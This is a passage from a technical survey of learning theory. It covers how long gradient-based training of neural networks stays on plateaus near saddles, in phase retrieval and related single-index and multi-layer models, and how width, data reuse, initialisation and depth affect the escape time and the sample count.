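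The sequence requires the target to have a linear part, which moves neurons towards w⋆ even when their overlap with it is zero. Berthier and colleagues proved that the sequence fails for targets such as t² − 1, whose constant and linear parts are both zero. Feature learning therefore does not always require an extra log d, but it does in phase retrieval under one-pass SGD.

### Feature learning before overfitting

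Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, tracked training in both regimes on a fixed training set with noisy labels. The target depends on one direction of the input and has a linear part. The network averages its neurons, which have unit-length weight vectors, and all output weights start at the same value. Training is in the mean-field regime if that value is of order 1 and in the lazy regime if it is of order √p. The number of examples is a fixed multiple of pd, and d tends to infinity before p does.

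| Time | Mean-field start | Lazy start |
|---|---|---|
| order 1/p | almost no change | the network learns the best linear fit |
| order 1 | neurons turn towards w⋆; training and test loss fall together | neurons move, but perpendicular to w⋆; only the training loss falls |
| order p | output weights grow to order √p; training loss reaches zero and test loss rises | if the training loss is not yet zero, output weights grow until it is; test loss rises |

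In the lazy regime, the network never finds w⋆, even though its weight vectors eventually move a substantial distance. This agrees with the theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues, which allows only a linear fit when there are far fewer than d² examples. Here the number of examples is a fixed multiple of pd, which is far less than d² when d is much larger than p. The network fits the part of the training labels that the linear fit doesn't explain as if it were noise.

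The mean-field network learns w⋆ but loses it if training continues. By the time the training loss reaches zero, the neurons' overlaps with w⋆ have shrunk to order 1/√p, and the test loss has risen to that of a kernel method. The best time to stop training is therefore after the network has learned w⋆ and before it fits the noise. The interval between these two points grows in proportion to p, so at a fixed ratio of examples to weights, wider networks overfit later.

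Most of these results come from statistical physics calculations that replace the errors on individual examples with Gaussian random functions. Simulations with 200 inputs agree with the predictions. Montanari and Urbani also proved, without the Gaussian approximation, that a network with bounded activations and a mean-field start cannot overfit substantially before a time of order p^(1/4).

They left targets that need time of order log d for future work. If the same holds for phase retrieval, the initial plateau would take up little of the time before overfitting, because log d is only 6.9 for d = 1,000 and the time to overfit grows with p.

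## Whether the logarithm comes from gradient descent or from the problem

In phase retrieval, one-pass SGD needs order d log d examples at every width. A lower bound with the same log d factor holds for a large class of algorithms, which suggests that the logarithm comes from the problem. But on the exact population loss, a single long gradient step finds the target, which suggests that the logarithm comes from taking small steps. Both arguments are correct, and they differ because the population loss has no sampling noise. With noisy gradients, a method needs order d² examples to escape in one step, or about log d steps with order d examples each.

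### A lower bound of log d queries

*On the Gap Between Strict-Saddles and True Convexity* (Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht, 2017) studies the search for the top eigenvector of a symmetric d × d matrix M. The algorithm can access M only by choosing a vector v and receiving the exact product Mv, which it uses to choose the next vector. It may use randomness and unlimited computation between queries. Up to a constant, Mv is the gradient of vᵀMv, so this setting covers every gradient method that maximises vᵀMv over unit vectors. The problem is benign in that every local maximum is global and every saddle is strict.

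Let γ be the size of the second-largest eigenvalue relative to the largest. When γ is below some constant, any algorithm that succeeds with constant probability on all such matrices needs at least order log d / log(1/γ) queries. The power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by M and rescales it, achieves this bound. For convex problems, by contrast, gradient methods can take a number of steps that does not depend on d.

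The proof uses random matrices of the form

M = λθθᵀ + W/√d,

where θ is a random unit vector and W is a symmetric matrix of standard Gaussian noise. The eigenvalues of the noise term lie roughly between −2 and 2, so for large λ the top eigenvector is close to θ and γ is about 2/λ. The answer to a query v is λ(θ·v)θ plus a noise vector of length about 1. In the first query θ·v is about 1/√d, so the noise is far longer than the part that points along θ, and the answer gives little information about θ.

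Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the squared overlap with θ is unlikely to grow by much more than a factor of 2λ² per query, however the algorithm chooses its queries. For λ = 10 this factor is 200, so growing from one millionth to order one takes at least about three queries, and growing from 10⁻¹² takes about twice as many. A standard argument based on Fano's inequality allows a growth factor of order log d per query, which proves only that order log d / log log d queries are needed. Simchowitz and colleagues removed the log log d factor by using a sharper measure of information and treating separately the rare runs in which the algorithm makes an unusually lucky query.

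### Many queries in each step

A network with p neurons computes p gradients per step, so each step counts as p queries. A limit on the total number of queries therefore barely constrains the number of steps a wide network takes. For example, in a million dimensions, log d is about 14, and 14 neurons could make 14 queries in one step.

*Tight Query Complexity Lower Bounds for PCA* (Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht, 2018) proves a stronger bound, which has the same problem. It shows that finding the top r eigenvectors requires on the order of r log d / √gap queries, where gap is the relative difference between the rth and (r + 1)th eigenvalues. The bound applies to block methods, which multiply several vectors by M at once, but counts each vector as a separate query.

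Using a moderate number of starting vectors does not help much. *Krylov Methods are (nearly) Optimal for Low-Rank Approximation* (2023) considers on the order of log d / √ε starting vectors, where ε is the target accuracy, and multiplies each by the matrix about the same number of times. On hard matrices, no combination of the resulting vectors has a correlation as high as ε with the top eigenvector.

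Kacham and Woodruff (2023), in *Lower Bounds on Adaptive Sensing for Matrix Recovery*, limited the number of rounds instead. In each round, the algorithm chooses k measurements in advance, each a weighted sum of the matrix entries. To recover a low-rank matrix from noisy measurements with probability 0.9, it needs at least order log(d²/k) / log log d rounds. Since p matrix–vector products amount to pd measurements, this becomes

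log(d/p) / log log d

rounds for p queries at a time. Block power iteration with p vectors takes order log(d/p) rounds, so the bound is tight up to the factor log log d.

In a million dimensions, ln(d/p) falls from 13.8 for one query per round to 6.9 for 1,000 queries, and to zero for a million, which reveal the whole matrix in a single round. The bound therefore does not rule out width shortening the plateau substantially once p is a power of d.

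Gradient flow on a quadratic network takes at least (1/12) ln(d/2) units of time to escape the plateau, even when p exceeds d. Block iteration does better because it can combine its vectors. With 1,000 random vectors in a million dimensions, the best combination has a squared overlap of about p/d = 0.001 with a given direction, while the best single vector has only about 0.000014. Near the plateau, each neuron amplifies only its own overlap, so at large widths the logarithm comes from gradient flow and not from a lack of queries.

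Block methods involve the same trade-off between steps and arithmetic as wide networks. Chen, Epperly and colleagues proved in *Does block size matter in randomized block Krylov low-rank approximation?* (2025) that approximating a matrix by one of rank k takes about the same total number of matrix-vector products for every block size from 1 to k. Larger blocks can still save time because, as *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) points out, multiplying a matrix by many vectors together is often much faster than multiplying it by each in turn.

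### One long step on the exact loss

The query bound weakens as γ shrinks and disappears when M has no noise. For M = λθθᵀ, the answer to any query is a multiple of θ, so a single query is enough. The population loss of phase retrieval is just as informative. For one neuron of length one with overlap m, its gradient along the sphere is 4m(mw − w⋆), which lies in the plane of w and w⋆ however small m is. A step with learning rate η gives

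(1 − 4ηm²)w + 4ηm w⋆,

which the algorithm then rescales to length one. With η = 1/(4m²) the first term vanishes, and the neuron lands exactly on w⋆ or −w⋆, both of which are solutions.

For m = 0.001, a typical overlap in a million dimensions, this learning rate is 250,000. A learning rate of 250 is enough to raise the overlap to 0.71. The step can also be chosen without knowing m in advance. Dividing the gradient by its length and taking a step of length one also raises the overlap to about 0.71, whatever the dimension.

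At a fixed learning rate η, each step multiplies the overlap m by 1 + 4η while m is small. Growing from 1/√d to order one therefore takes about ½ ln d / ln(1 + 4η) steps. In a million dimensions, that is 21 steps for η = 0.1 and two for η = 10. Gradient flow is the limit of small η, in which m grows at a rate proportional to itself. On the exact population loss, the logarithm therefore comes from the small steps.

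### The price of fewer steps

SGD does not have access to the exact gradient, and a single example moves w mostly sideways. Averaging over n fresh examples leaves a sideways error of length about √(48d/n) when the labels are free of noise. The useful part has length 4|m|, or 4/√d at a typical start. The two are equal at

n = 3d²,

which is 3 million examples for d = 1,000 and 3 trillion for d = 1,000,000. With fewer examples, one long step mostly adds noise to w.

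Several shorter steps need far less data. Suppose SGD takes R steps, each with a batch of fresh examples, and each multiplies the overlap by the same factor d^(1/(2R)). The useful part of a step multiplies the overlap by 1 + 4η, and the sideways error then reduces it by lengthening w before the rescaling. Choosing η to minimise the batch size gives a total of

n = 3R(d^(1/R) − 1)d

examples. This estimate treats the overlap as small throughout and leaves out random fluctuations along w⋆.

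| Steps | Examples, d = 1,000 | Examples, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 3.0 trillion |
| 2 | 184,000 | 6.0 billion |
| 3 | 81,000 | 891 million |
| 5 | 44,700 | 223 million |
| 10 | 29,900 | 89 million |
| many | 20,700 | 41 million |

As the number of steps grows, the total approaches 3d ln d, the leading term of the count for one-pass SGD. About ln d steps bring it within a factor of 1.7 of this limit. If the number of steps is fixed at R, the total grows like d^(1+1/R), which has no logarithm but grows faster than d ln d.

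Width does not change this trade-off. It can lower every entry in the table by up to a factor of six, as in one-pass SGD, but it does not change how the entries depend on R and d.

The query bounds come from the same noise. Kacham and Woodruff showed that noisy measurements of a low-rank matrix give the same information as exact measurements of the sum of that matrix and a Gaussian matrix. In their setting, too, an algorithm with far fewer than log d / log log d rounds needs order d² measurements in total. No theorem extends their bound to SGD on phase retrieval, where each example gives a different kind of measurement, but the estimate above has the same form.

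### Spectral initialisation

The number of examples drops to order d if an algorithm can use each one more than once. Consider the matrix

(1/n)(y₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙxₙᵀ).

For noiseless phase retrieval, the average of this matrix is I + 2w⋆w⋆ᵀ, so with enough examples its top eigenvector points roughly along w⋆. Spectral initialisation starts the weights at this eigenvector. The initial overlap with w⋆ is then of order one, and the time gradient descent needs from there no longer grows with d.

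A few very large labels can dominate the matrix, so the best versions first transform each label. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (Chen, Shen and Xu, 2026) gives the optimal transformation, which replaces y by (y − 1)/(√(2n/d) + y − 1). The transformed value stays below 1 however large the label is. With this transformation, the eigenvector has a non-vanishing overlap with w⋆ once n exceeds d/2. When n is below d/2, no method can achieve this if the entries of w⋆ are random Gaussian numbers.

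The power method starts from a random vector whose overlap with the eigenvector is again about 1/√d, and it still needs order log d multiplications to amplify that overlap. Spectral initialisation therefore removes the logarithm from the number of examples but not from the number of passes over the data.

### Message passing from a random start

Chen and colleagues showed that approximate message passing, an iterative method, can reach the same thresholds without a separate initialisation. Each iteration multiplies the current estimate by the matrix of all n inputs, applies a non-linear function that also depends on the labels, and multiplies the result by the transposed matrix. Because every iteration uses the same data, part of each estimate feeds back into later ones. A correction term subtracts this feedback, so the remaining errors behave almost like fresh Gaussian noise.

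They write the estimate as ρw⋆ plus noise, scaled so that ρ is about 1/√d at a random start and the overlap is ρ/√(1 + ρ²). Early in the run,

new ρ ≈ √(2n/d) · ρ + random noise of variance 5/d.

If n exceeds d/2, the factor is greater than 1 and ρ grows. The overlap then provably reaches a positive constant within order log n iterations, with a failure probability of order n⁻¹⁰. For n between d/2 and about 1.13d, the overlap settles at a value that approaches 0.92 as n/d approaches 1.13. For larger n, the method reaches any fixed accuracy within order log n iterations.

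If we ignore the noise, ρ grows to order one in about ln d / ln(2n/d) iterations. In a million dimensions, this is about 76 iterations for n = 0.6d, 20 for n = d and 10 for n = 2d. The noise slightly reduces the number of iterations. For n = d, it has the same effect as raising the initial ρ² from 1/d to 6/d, which removes between two and three of the 20 iterations.

The iterations closely resemble a power method. Before ρ becomes large, they approximate the top eigenvector calculation in the optimal spectral method, so the logarithm appears in both for the same reason. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of iterations, so it does not rule out faster algorithms. The classical theory of this method covers a fixed number of iterations, which is too few to leave a random start in high dimension, and several later analyses stop at order log n / log log n. The new proof builds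 on recent work that analyzes the method over more iterations in related problems.

Reusing data does not necessarily take more arithmetic. In a million dimensions, ten iterations on the same 2 million examples take about 8 × 10¹³ operations. One-pass SGD with a single neuron takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to lower the loss by 10 per cent, because it needs 34.5 million examples.

### Learning rates that change the exponent

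Data reuse can have a larger effect when SGD takes two steps on the same example. Let z = w·x. The first step, with learning rate η, adds roughly ηyσ′(z)x to w. Since x has squared length d, the neuron's input on the same example changes from z to about z + ηd·yσ′(z). The second step then uses the slope of σ at this shifted input, and expanding it gives

yσ′(z) + ηd · y²σ′(z)σ″(z) + …

The later terms contain y², y³ and higher powers, so the second step acts as if the labels had gone through a non-linear transformation. For some targets this lowers the information exponent. The target t³ − 3t has exponent 3, but its square has exponent 2 and its cube has exponent 1.

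Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, showed that this benefit depends on the learning rate η. If ηd is too small, the extra terms are negligible and the number of examples needed depends on the information exponent, as in ordinary one-pass SGD. If ηd is of order one, the number needed depends on the generative exponent instead.

Full-batch gradient flow reuses every example at all times, yet the best proven upper bounds on the number of samples it needs still depend on the information exponent. This may be because the terms in y² and y³ vanish when the steps are infinitely small. The bounds are only upper limits, so gradient flow may need fewer samples.

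Training the output weight, like reusing examples, can produce higher powers of the labels. Tsiolis and colleagues trained the output weight first, with a large learning rate, and then the weight vector. The new output weight contains a term proportional to y, which multiplies the y already in the next gradient and produces y². This works with fresh examples and the ordinary squared loss.

None of these methods lowers the exponent for phase retrieval. The label (w⋆·x)² is the same for w⋆ and −w⋆, and so is any function of the label. The transformed target is therefore still even, so its linear Hermite coefficient is zero and its exponent cannot fall below 2. Larger learning rates can turn a harder saddle into one with exponent 2, but they do not turn the phase retrieval saddle into a constant slope.

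### Inputs with uneven variance

All the estimates so far assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction, but in real data a few directions often account for most of the variance. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) studies phase retrieval when the input variance in direction i is proportional to i^(−a), where a is greater than 1 and the variances add up to 1. It analyzes gradient flow on the population loss for a single neuron whose weight vector can change length.

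The escape still takes order log d, but the overlap grows faster for larger a because the network quickly learns the directions with the most variance. The logarithm has a partly different cause here. For a = 2, a short calculation gives a random weight vector a typical overlap of about 0.6 with w⋆ when each direction is weighted by its variance, and this overlap does not shrink as d grows. But if w starts at length one, the initial output is only about 1/d, while the labels are of order one. Much of the escape time is therefore spent increasing the length of w, and starting with w √d times longer would largely avoid this delay.

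The rest of training is slower than with equal variances. After the escape, the neuron's output variance and its overlap with the target come within ε of their final values in a time of at most order

ε^(−2a/(a−1)) log(1/ε).

For a = 2, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this limit by 20,000. Even then, the weights in low-variance directions can be far from those of w⋆, because errors there hardly affect the loss. Braun and colleagues found that the average squared error of the weights stays almost constant until the loss has nearly converged, then falls slowly as the model learns the remaining directions.

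### Two coupled layers

Depth can produce a logarithm even when the target of each layer has a constant slope. In *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, Dai and Bruna (2026) analysed a simple convolutional network whose input is d patches of d numbers each. The first layer multiplies every patch by the same weight vector and applies a non-linearity. The second layer combines the d results with another weight vector and applies the non-linearity again. A teacher of the same form generates the labels, and the non-linearity has information exponent 1.

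If one layer already matched the teacher, the other would feel a steady pull from the start. At a random start, neither does. Let ρ and χ be the overlaps of the first and second layers with their targets. Apart from small corrections,

dρ/dt ≥ aχ and dχ/dt ≥ aρ

for some constant a > 0 while both are small. The pull on each layer is proportional to the other's overlap, as in the two-weight loss ½(1 − uv)². The sum ρ + χ grows exponentially from about 1/√d, while the difference between them shrinks relative to the sum, so both overlaps reach order one after a time of order log d.

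With a learning rate of order 1/(d log d), one-pass SGD needs order d log² d examples for this phase. One logarithm comes from the escape time and the other from the smaller learning rate, which the proof uses to control the noise. The proof also requires that no single coordinate dominate the teacher's weight vectors. After this phase, a learning rate of order 1/d is small enough, and reaching an overlap of 1 − ε takes order d log(1/ε) more examples.

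### How width compares

The escape time is roughly the logarithm of the factor by which the overlap must grow, divided by the growth rate. Sampling noise determines how many examples each unit of time requires. The remedies differ in which of these quantities they change.

| Change | Main effect | What still grows with log d |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network | up to six times less noise variance; slightly better best start | examples and steps |
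| Batches of order d² fresh examples | noise low enough for one long step | nothing, but the data grow as d² |
| Spectral initialisation | starting overlap of order one | multiplications to find the eigenvector |
| Message passing | growth by √(2n/d) per iteration on reused data | iterations |
| Larger learning rate | faster growth for some targets with exponent above 2 | examples, if the new exponent is 2 |
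| Uneven input variance | better starting direction and faster growth | escape time from a start of length one |

Width mostly affects the noise, and this saves at most a constant factor. When the dimension d is one million, message passing can recover w⋆ to any fixed accuracy from slightly more than 1.13 million noiseless examples. Its advantage over one-pass SGD grows with log d.

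## Whether width helps with harder saddles

Phase retrieval has information exponent 2, and the time spent on its first plateau grows only as log d, where d is the dimension. With a larger exponent, that time grows as a power of d. In 1,000 dimensions, raising the exponent from 2 to 4 makes the plateau last about 180 times longer and multiplies the number of examples needed by more than 100,000.

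### From a logarithm to a power of d

Near the plateau, the pull on a neuron is proportional to m^(k−1), where m is its overlap with w⋆ and k is the information exponent. In suitable units of time,

dm/dt = m^(k−1).

For k = 2 the overlap grows exponentially. For larger k, starting from m₀, it reaches m at time

t = (m₀^(−(k−2)) − m^(−(k−2))) / (k − 2).

With m₀ = 1/√d, reaching an overlap of order one takes about d^((k−2)/2)/(k − 2) units of time. The table gives the time to reach an overlap of ½. It also gives the number of examples one-pass SGD needs according to the theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues, with constants set to 1 and further logarithmic factors omitted.

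| Exponent | Time, d = 1,000 | Time, d = 1,000,000 | Order of examples | Examples, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.2 | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | 30 | 998 | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | 498 | 500,000 | d³ | 1 billion |

Most of the additional time passes before the overlap changes noticeably. In a million dimensions, the first doubling of the overlap takes 11 per cent of the total time for exponent 2, 50 per cent for exponent 3 and 75 per cent for exponent 4.

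The number of examples grows faster than the time because a weaker pull also requires a smaller learning rate. At a learning rate of γ/d, one example increases the overlap by about γm^(k−1)/d, while the sideways part of the step reduces it by about γ²m/d. The pull is stronger only if γ is below about m^(k−2), which is d^(−(k−2)/2) at a random start. One unit of time takes d/γ examples, so the total is of order

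d × d^((k−2)/2) × d^((k−2)/2) = d^(k−1).

As in phase retrieval, width can raise the limit on γ only by a constant factor.

### Wide networks still converge

A long wait does not prevent global convergence. Glasgow and colleagues proved this for single-index targets with an even exponent k of at least 4. The student averages neurons of length one and uses the target function as its activation. This function is an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients. It has to be even because otherwise neurons that start with a negative overlap could get stuck there.

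They showed that an infinitely wide student, trained by gradient flow on the population loss, brings the loss down to δ² within a time of order

d^((k−2)/2) · δ^(−(k−1)).

The paper's introduction gives the power of d as d^(k/2), but the theorem and its proof give a smaller one, which is the same as for a single neuron. For k = 4, the guaranteed time grows in proportion to d even with infinitely many neurons.

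The theorem also covers finite networks trained on a fixed set of noisy examples. With at least d^(13k) neurons and d^(11k) examples, such a network stays close to the infinite one until the loss is low. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, this means at least 10¹⁵⁶ neurons. No network could be that large, but the width is polynomial in d. The standard comparison requires a width exponential in d for this target because of its factor exp(T). According to Glasgow and colleagues, this is the first such result with polynomial width for training times longer than log d.

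The required sample size is also far from practical. Kernel methods need about d^q examples for a target of degree q, so for k = 4 the guarantee of d⁴⁴ examples improves on them only if q is above 44.

### An earlier start and a slower finish

Width changes the shape of the loss curve but not the power of d in the escape time. A neuron's starting overlap is z/√d, where z is approximately a standard Gaussian variable. For k = 4, the growth law gives an escape time of about d/(2z²), so the middle half of random neurons would escape between times 0.38d and 4.9d. For k = 2, the middle half would escape within 1.3 units of time of one another, whatever the dimension.

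A wide network lowers its loss by 10 per cent once about 5 per cent of its neurons have reached w⋆ or −w⋆. For k = 4, this happens at about 0.13d, while the median single neuron takes about 1.1d. Width therefore makes the first visible progress happen about eight times sooner, a larger speedup than in phase retrieval, but the time this takes still grows in proportion to d.

The end of training is much slower. The output stays too small until the neurons that started with almost no overlap finally arrive, and the pull on them weakens as the error shrinks. Together, these effects make the loss fall like t^(−2/3), which agrees with the factor δ⁻³ in the theorem. Reducing the loss by a factor of 100 therefore takes 1,000 times as long. A single neuron, by contrast, converges exponentially once it has escaped.

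### Why the approximation error stays polynomial

The standard comparison lets the distance δ between a neuron of the finite network and its copy in the infinite one grow at the maximum rate. For k = 4 in 1,000 dimensions, that rate is about 3 and the training time is about 500, which allows growth by a factor of e¹⁵⁰⁰.

Near a high-order saddle, the distance actually grows much more slowly. Two copies with slightly different overlaps separate at a rate given by the derivative of their speed. Since the speed is m^(k−1), this derivative is (k − 1)m^(k−2), or (k − 1)/m times the speed. Therefore

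dδ/dt = (k − 1) · (δ/m) · dm/dt,

and δ grows in proportion to m^(k−1). While the overlap grows from 1/√d to 1, the distance grows by a factor of only d^((k−1)/2). This is about 32,000 in the example, however long the escape takes. Glasgow and colleagues call this property self-concordance: where neurons are slow, errors also grow slowly.

Neurons with a starting overlap far below 1/√d need separate treatment, because the ratio of their final to their initial overlap could be very large. But such a neuron moves so slowly that its overlap at most doubles during most of training. Together, the two cases show that the growth of δ over a time t is at most of order t^((k−1)/(k−2)).

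Errors could still become exponentially large by passing from neuron to neuron. One neuron could amplify an error while it escapes, then push a second neuron slightly off course. The second neuron would amplify the error again during its own escape. A long chain of such steps would multiply many polynomial factors. Glasgow and colleagues ruled this out by averaging. Neurons that have not yet reached w⋆ or −w⋆ point in widely different directions, so they exert little force on one another, and they escape at different times. Close to w⋆, the loss surface curves upwards, so small errors shrink.

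This proof does not work for exponent 2, because all the neurons then escape at about the same time, but the standard comparison already covers that case.

The widths in the theorem appear to be far larger than necessary. Glasgow and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and compared each with a much wider network whose initial neurons included those of the smaller one. From the smallest width they plotted, 4,096 neurons, the squared difference between the outputs fell at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the width of the smaller network. This also held for targets outside the theorem, including the product of four ±1 coordinates and a target that differed from the student's activation. They looked for a target on which the approximation fails and found none. The experiments used only one small input dimension d, so they do not show how the necessary width grows with d.

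### When exponential width would help

The limit on how fast an infinitely wide network can escape a saddle depends on keeping the neurons' lengths fixed. Glasgow and colleagues describe how a network of homogeneous neurons could escape faster if their lengths were allowed to change.

Some rare neurons start with an overlap of at least d^(−1/k). By the growth law, they reach w⋆ in a time of order d^((k−2)/k), much less than d^((k−2)/2). They make up only about exp(−d^((k−2)/k)) of all neurons, but after that their lengths can grow exponentially. After another period of order d^((k−2)/k), they are long enough to dominate the output.

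With infinite width, the escape time for k = 4 would fall from order d to order √d. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a reduction from thousands of units to about a hundred. But it would require neurons that start with an overlap of at least 0.1, and only about one random neuron in 10²³ does. At any polynomial width, Glasgow and colleagues expect the usual time of order d^((k−2)/2). Their argument is heuristic, but it suggests that infinite width can lower the power of d for harder saddles, though it cannot remove the logarithm in phase retrieval.

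### Teachers as wide as the input

With a single hidden direction, extra neurons are all trained to align with that same direction. Zhou and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which teacher and student have the same width p, which grows in proportion to d. Both networks have random Gaussian starting weights, fixed output weights and the scale factor 1/√p. They trained the student with one-pass SGD.

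With learning rate η, the student first learns the linear part of the target, in order d/η steps, and then the quadratic part, in order d²/η steps. It then matches the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, which a kernel method also learns from order d² examples, and the loss plateaus. The student's weight matrix now equals the teacher's up to a rotation that mixes the neurons, so no student neuron resembles any particular teacher neuron yet. The typical overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron is still about 1/√d.

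Leaving this plateau requires specialisation, in which individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons. The lowest Hermite degree above 2 in the activation drives it. Zhou and colleagues call this degree r. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for the ReLU. They estimate that specialisation takes a number of examples of order

p^r / (log p)^(r−2).

A single neuron learning from a single-neuron teacher with information exponent r needs about d^(r−1) examples. When the teacher has p neurons, with p proportional to d, the wide network needs about p times as many, because each teacher neuron contributes only a small part of the output and each student neuron must align with one of the p teacher neurons.

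The logarithm is a small benefit of width. A student neuron can specialise towards any of p teacher neurons, and its largest starting overlap is about √(2 ln p) times a typical one, or 3.7 times for p = 1,000. A larger starting overlap both shortens the growth phase and permits a larger learning rate, so the logarithm enters twice.

With all constants set to 1, a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons would need about 2 × 10¹⁰ examples to specialise, or about 21,000 for each of its million weights. Doubling both the inputs and the neurons would multiply the number of examples needed by about 13.

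Specialisation is faster once the network has learned the quadratic part. Each example still pushes the weights in random directions, mostly because of the linear and quadratic parts of the activation. But many of these pushes would spoil the quadratic fit, and the training dynamics correct them long before specialisation begins. Zhou and colleagues call this effect quadratic shielding. It permits a larger learning rate and shortens specialisation by a factor that depends only on the activation, about 75 for the ReLU. The time specialisation takes still scales with the same power of p.

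These results are estimates rather than proofs. Zhou and colleagues assume that the weights remain consistent with the quadratic fit. They tested this by measuring how far the overlaps drift on the plateau, and found that noise from the learned parts largely cancels over long periods.

Their simulations used a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and networks with up to 560 inputs and 560 neurons. The time to specialise followed a shorter law,

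p^(1+r/2) / (log p)^((r−2)/2),

which leaves out the noise limit on the learning rate. For the ReLU this grows roughly like p³ instead of p⁴. Shielding may explain why a fixed rate still worked at these sizes. Since shielding raises the largest usable rate only by a constant factor, the theory implies that a fixed rate eventually becomes too large as the network grows.

The teacher and student always have the same width, so these results do not show whether a student wider than its teacher would specialise sooner. Extra neurons might still help the student reach a lower final loss. Beyond its linear part, the ReLU has only even Hermite terms, so a student neuron is equally likely to turn towards a teacher neuron or directly away from it. With fixed output weights, the reversed neurons leave the student stuck at a higher loss. Zhou and colleagues connect this to the spurious minima that Safran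 and Shamir found. Adding one or two neurons often removed those minima.

### Several small layers

Depth can produce the same growth law even for targets with information exponent 1. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied fully connected networks in which the first b layers start with weights of a small size ε and the remaining layers start at order one. The activation is smooth, zero at zero and increasing there, as tanh, GELU and SiLU are. They proved that under gradient flow the escape time is of order

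- 1/Γ for one small layer,
- (1/Γ) log(1/ε) for two,
- (1/Γ) ε^(−(b−2)) for three or more.

Here Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], which measures how strongly the labels correlate with the inputs.

A chain of b equal weights w shows where these rates come from. The output is proportional to w^b, so near zero each weight grows at a rate proportional to Γw^(b−1). This is the growth law of a single neuron, with b in place of the information exponent and ε in place of 1/√d. For Γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, adding a fourth small layer increases the escape time from about 100 time units for the three-factor loss to about 5,000.

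The power of ε in the escape time depends on the number of small layers, not on the total depth. A ten-layer network with two small layers escapes in time of order log(1/ε), while a three-layer network with three small layers takes time of order 1/ε.

The proof has to show that the small layers grow together. In a linear network, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers constant, just as it keeps u² − v² constant in the two-weight example. A smooth activation σ breaks this rule by an amount that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a neuron. This quantity is much smaller than z near the origin, and Rawal and DeWeese proved that the resulting imbalance stays negligible until the network escapes. The layers that start at order one hardly move before then.

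Layer width affects only the constant in front of these rates. The theorem does not give this constant, so width could still have a substantial effect at a particular ε. But the theorem implies that no fixed width turns a power of 1/ε into a logarithm.

This kind of plateau is easier to avoid than the one in phase retrieval, because we can choose ε. Starting all but one or two of the layers at order one removes the power law. In phase retrieval, the starting overlap is 1/√d because the direction of w⋆ is unknown. The theorem does not apply to phase retrieval, since the target is even and therefore has Γ = 0.

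Γ can also be small when the target has linear parts, because the linear parts of different features can cancel. In experiments with two teacher neurons of equal strength, the escape time grew in proportion to 1/Γ as their contributions rotated towards cancelling each other. It was also proportional to 1/Γ for networks trained on images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with Γ computed directly from the training set.

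### Finding a faster way out

In deep ReLU networks, width can affect which route training takes away from the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied these routes. They call a direction in weight space an escape direction if gradient flow near the origin follows it in a straight line. Each escape direction has a speed v. In a network with three layers, the distance c from the origin then obeys

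dc/dt = v c²,

so the escape takes about 1/(vc₀) units of time from a small starting distance c₀.

Their example has eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with labels that alternate between +1 and −1. If every weight matrix has rank one, the network can do no more than a single neuron, and the highest possible speed is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A direction whose first weight matrix has rank two reaches 0.5, using four neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

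Bantzis and colleagues trained networks of different widths on an approximation of the loss near the origin, with the total size of the weights held fixed. The wider the network, the more often training found an escape direction with a speed above 0.414. They suggest that a wide network is more likely to contain a group of neurons that already resembles the best direction, and that this group then outgrows the others.

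In this example, raising the speed from 0.414 to 0.5 shortens the escape by only 17 per cent, and the time still grows like 1/c₀. On other data the best direction could be much faster than those that narrow networks find, but width may not be an efficient way to find it. Finding the best direction is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, and Bantzis and colleagues note that an exponential number of neurons might be necessary in the worst case.

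Extra width in the later layers seems to help little. Bantzis and colleagues proved that in the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices are closer to rank one in deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest contribute at most a fraction of order 1/√ℓ to the sum of squared singular values.

### A series of saddles

All these times refer to a single saddle. Rawal and DeWeese cite a 2017 result by Du, Jin and others that plain gradient descent can take exponential time to pass a series of saddles, even though it almost never converges to any of them.

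In a simple model of how this can happen, training passes 20 strict saddles, each with its own escape coordinate, and all these coordinates start at 0.01. Near each saddle, the current escape coordinate grows like eᵗ while those of the later saddles shrink like e^(−t). The first escape takes 4.6 units of time. By then, the second coordinate has shrunk to 0.0001, so the second escape takes 9.2 units, and the third takes 18.4. Each escape takes twice as long as the one before, so passing all 20 saddles takes about 4.8 million units.

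Random perturbations prevent this accumulation. If a small random push near each saddle restores the escape coordinate to about 0.01, each escape takes 4.6 units and all 20 take 92. Rawal and DeWeese cite several proofs that perturbed or stochastic gradient descent escapes saddles efficiently if the saddles have a direction of negative curvature and the noise meets certain conditions.

Random perturbations do not shorten the first plateau of phase retrieval, because they only recreate a random start. With an information exponent of 3 or more, or with three or more small layers, the Hessian at the saddle has no negative eigenvalue, so these proofs do not apply.

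A series of saddles would also make it harder for a finite network to approximate an infinite one. Glasgow and colleagues point out that if a constant share of the neurons came exponentially close to a saddle, we could no longer expect a network of polynomial width to stay close to the infinite network. They speculate that adding a tiny amount of noise to training might restore the agreement.

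## Whether trained networks show the same pattern

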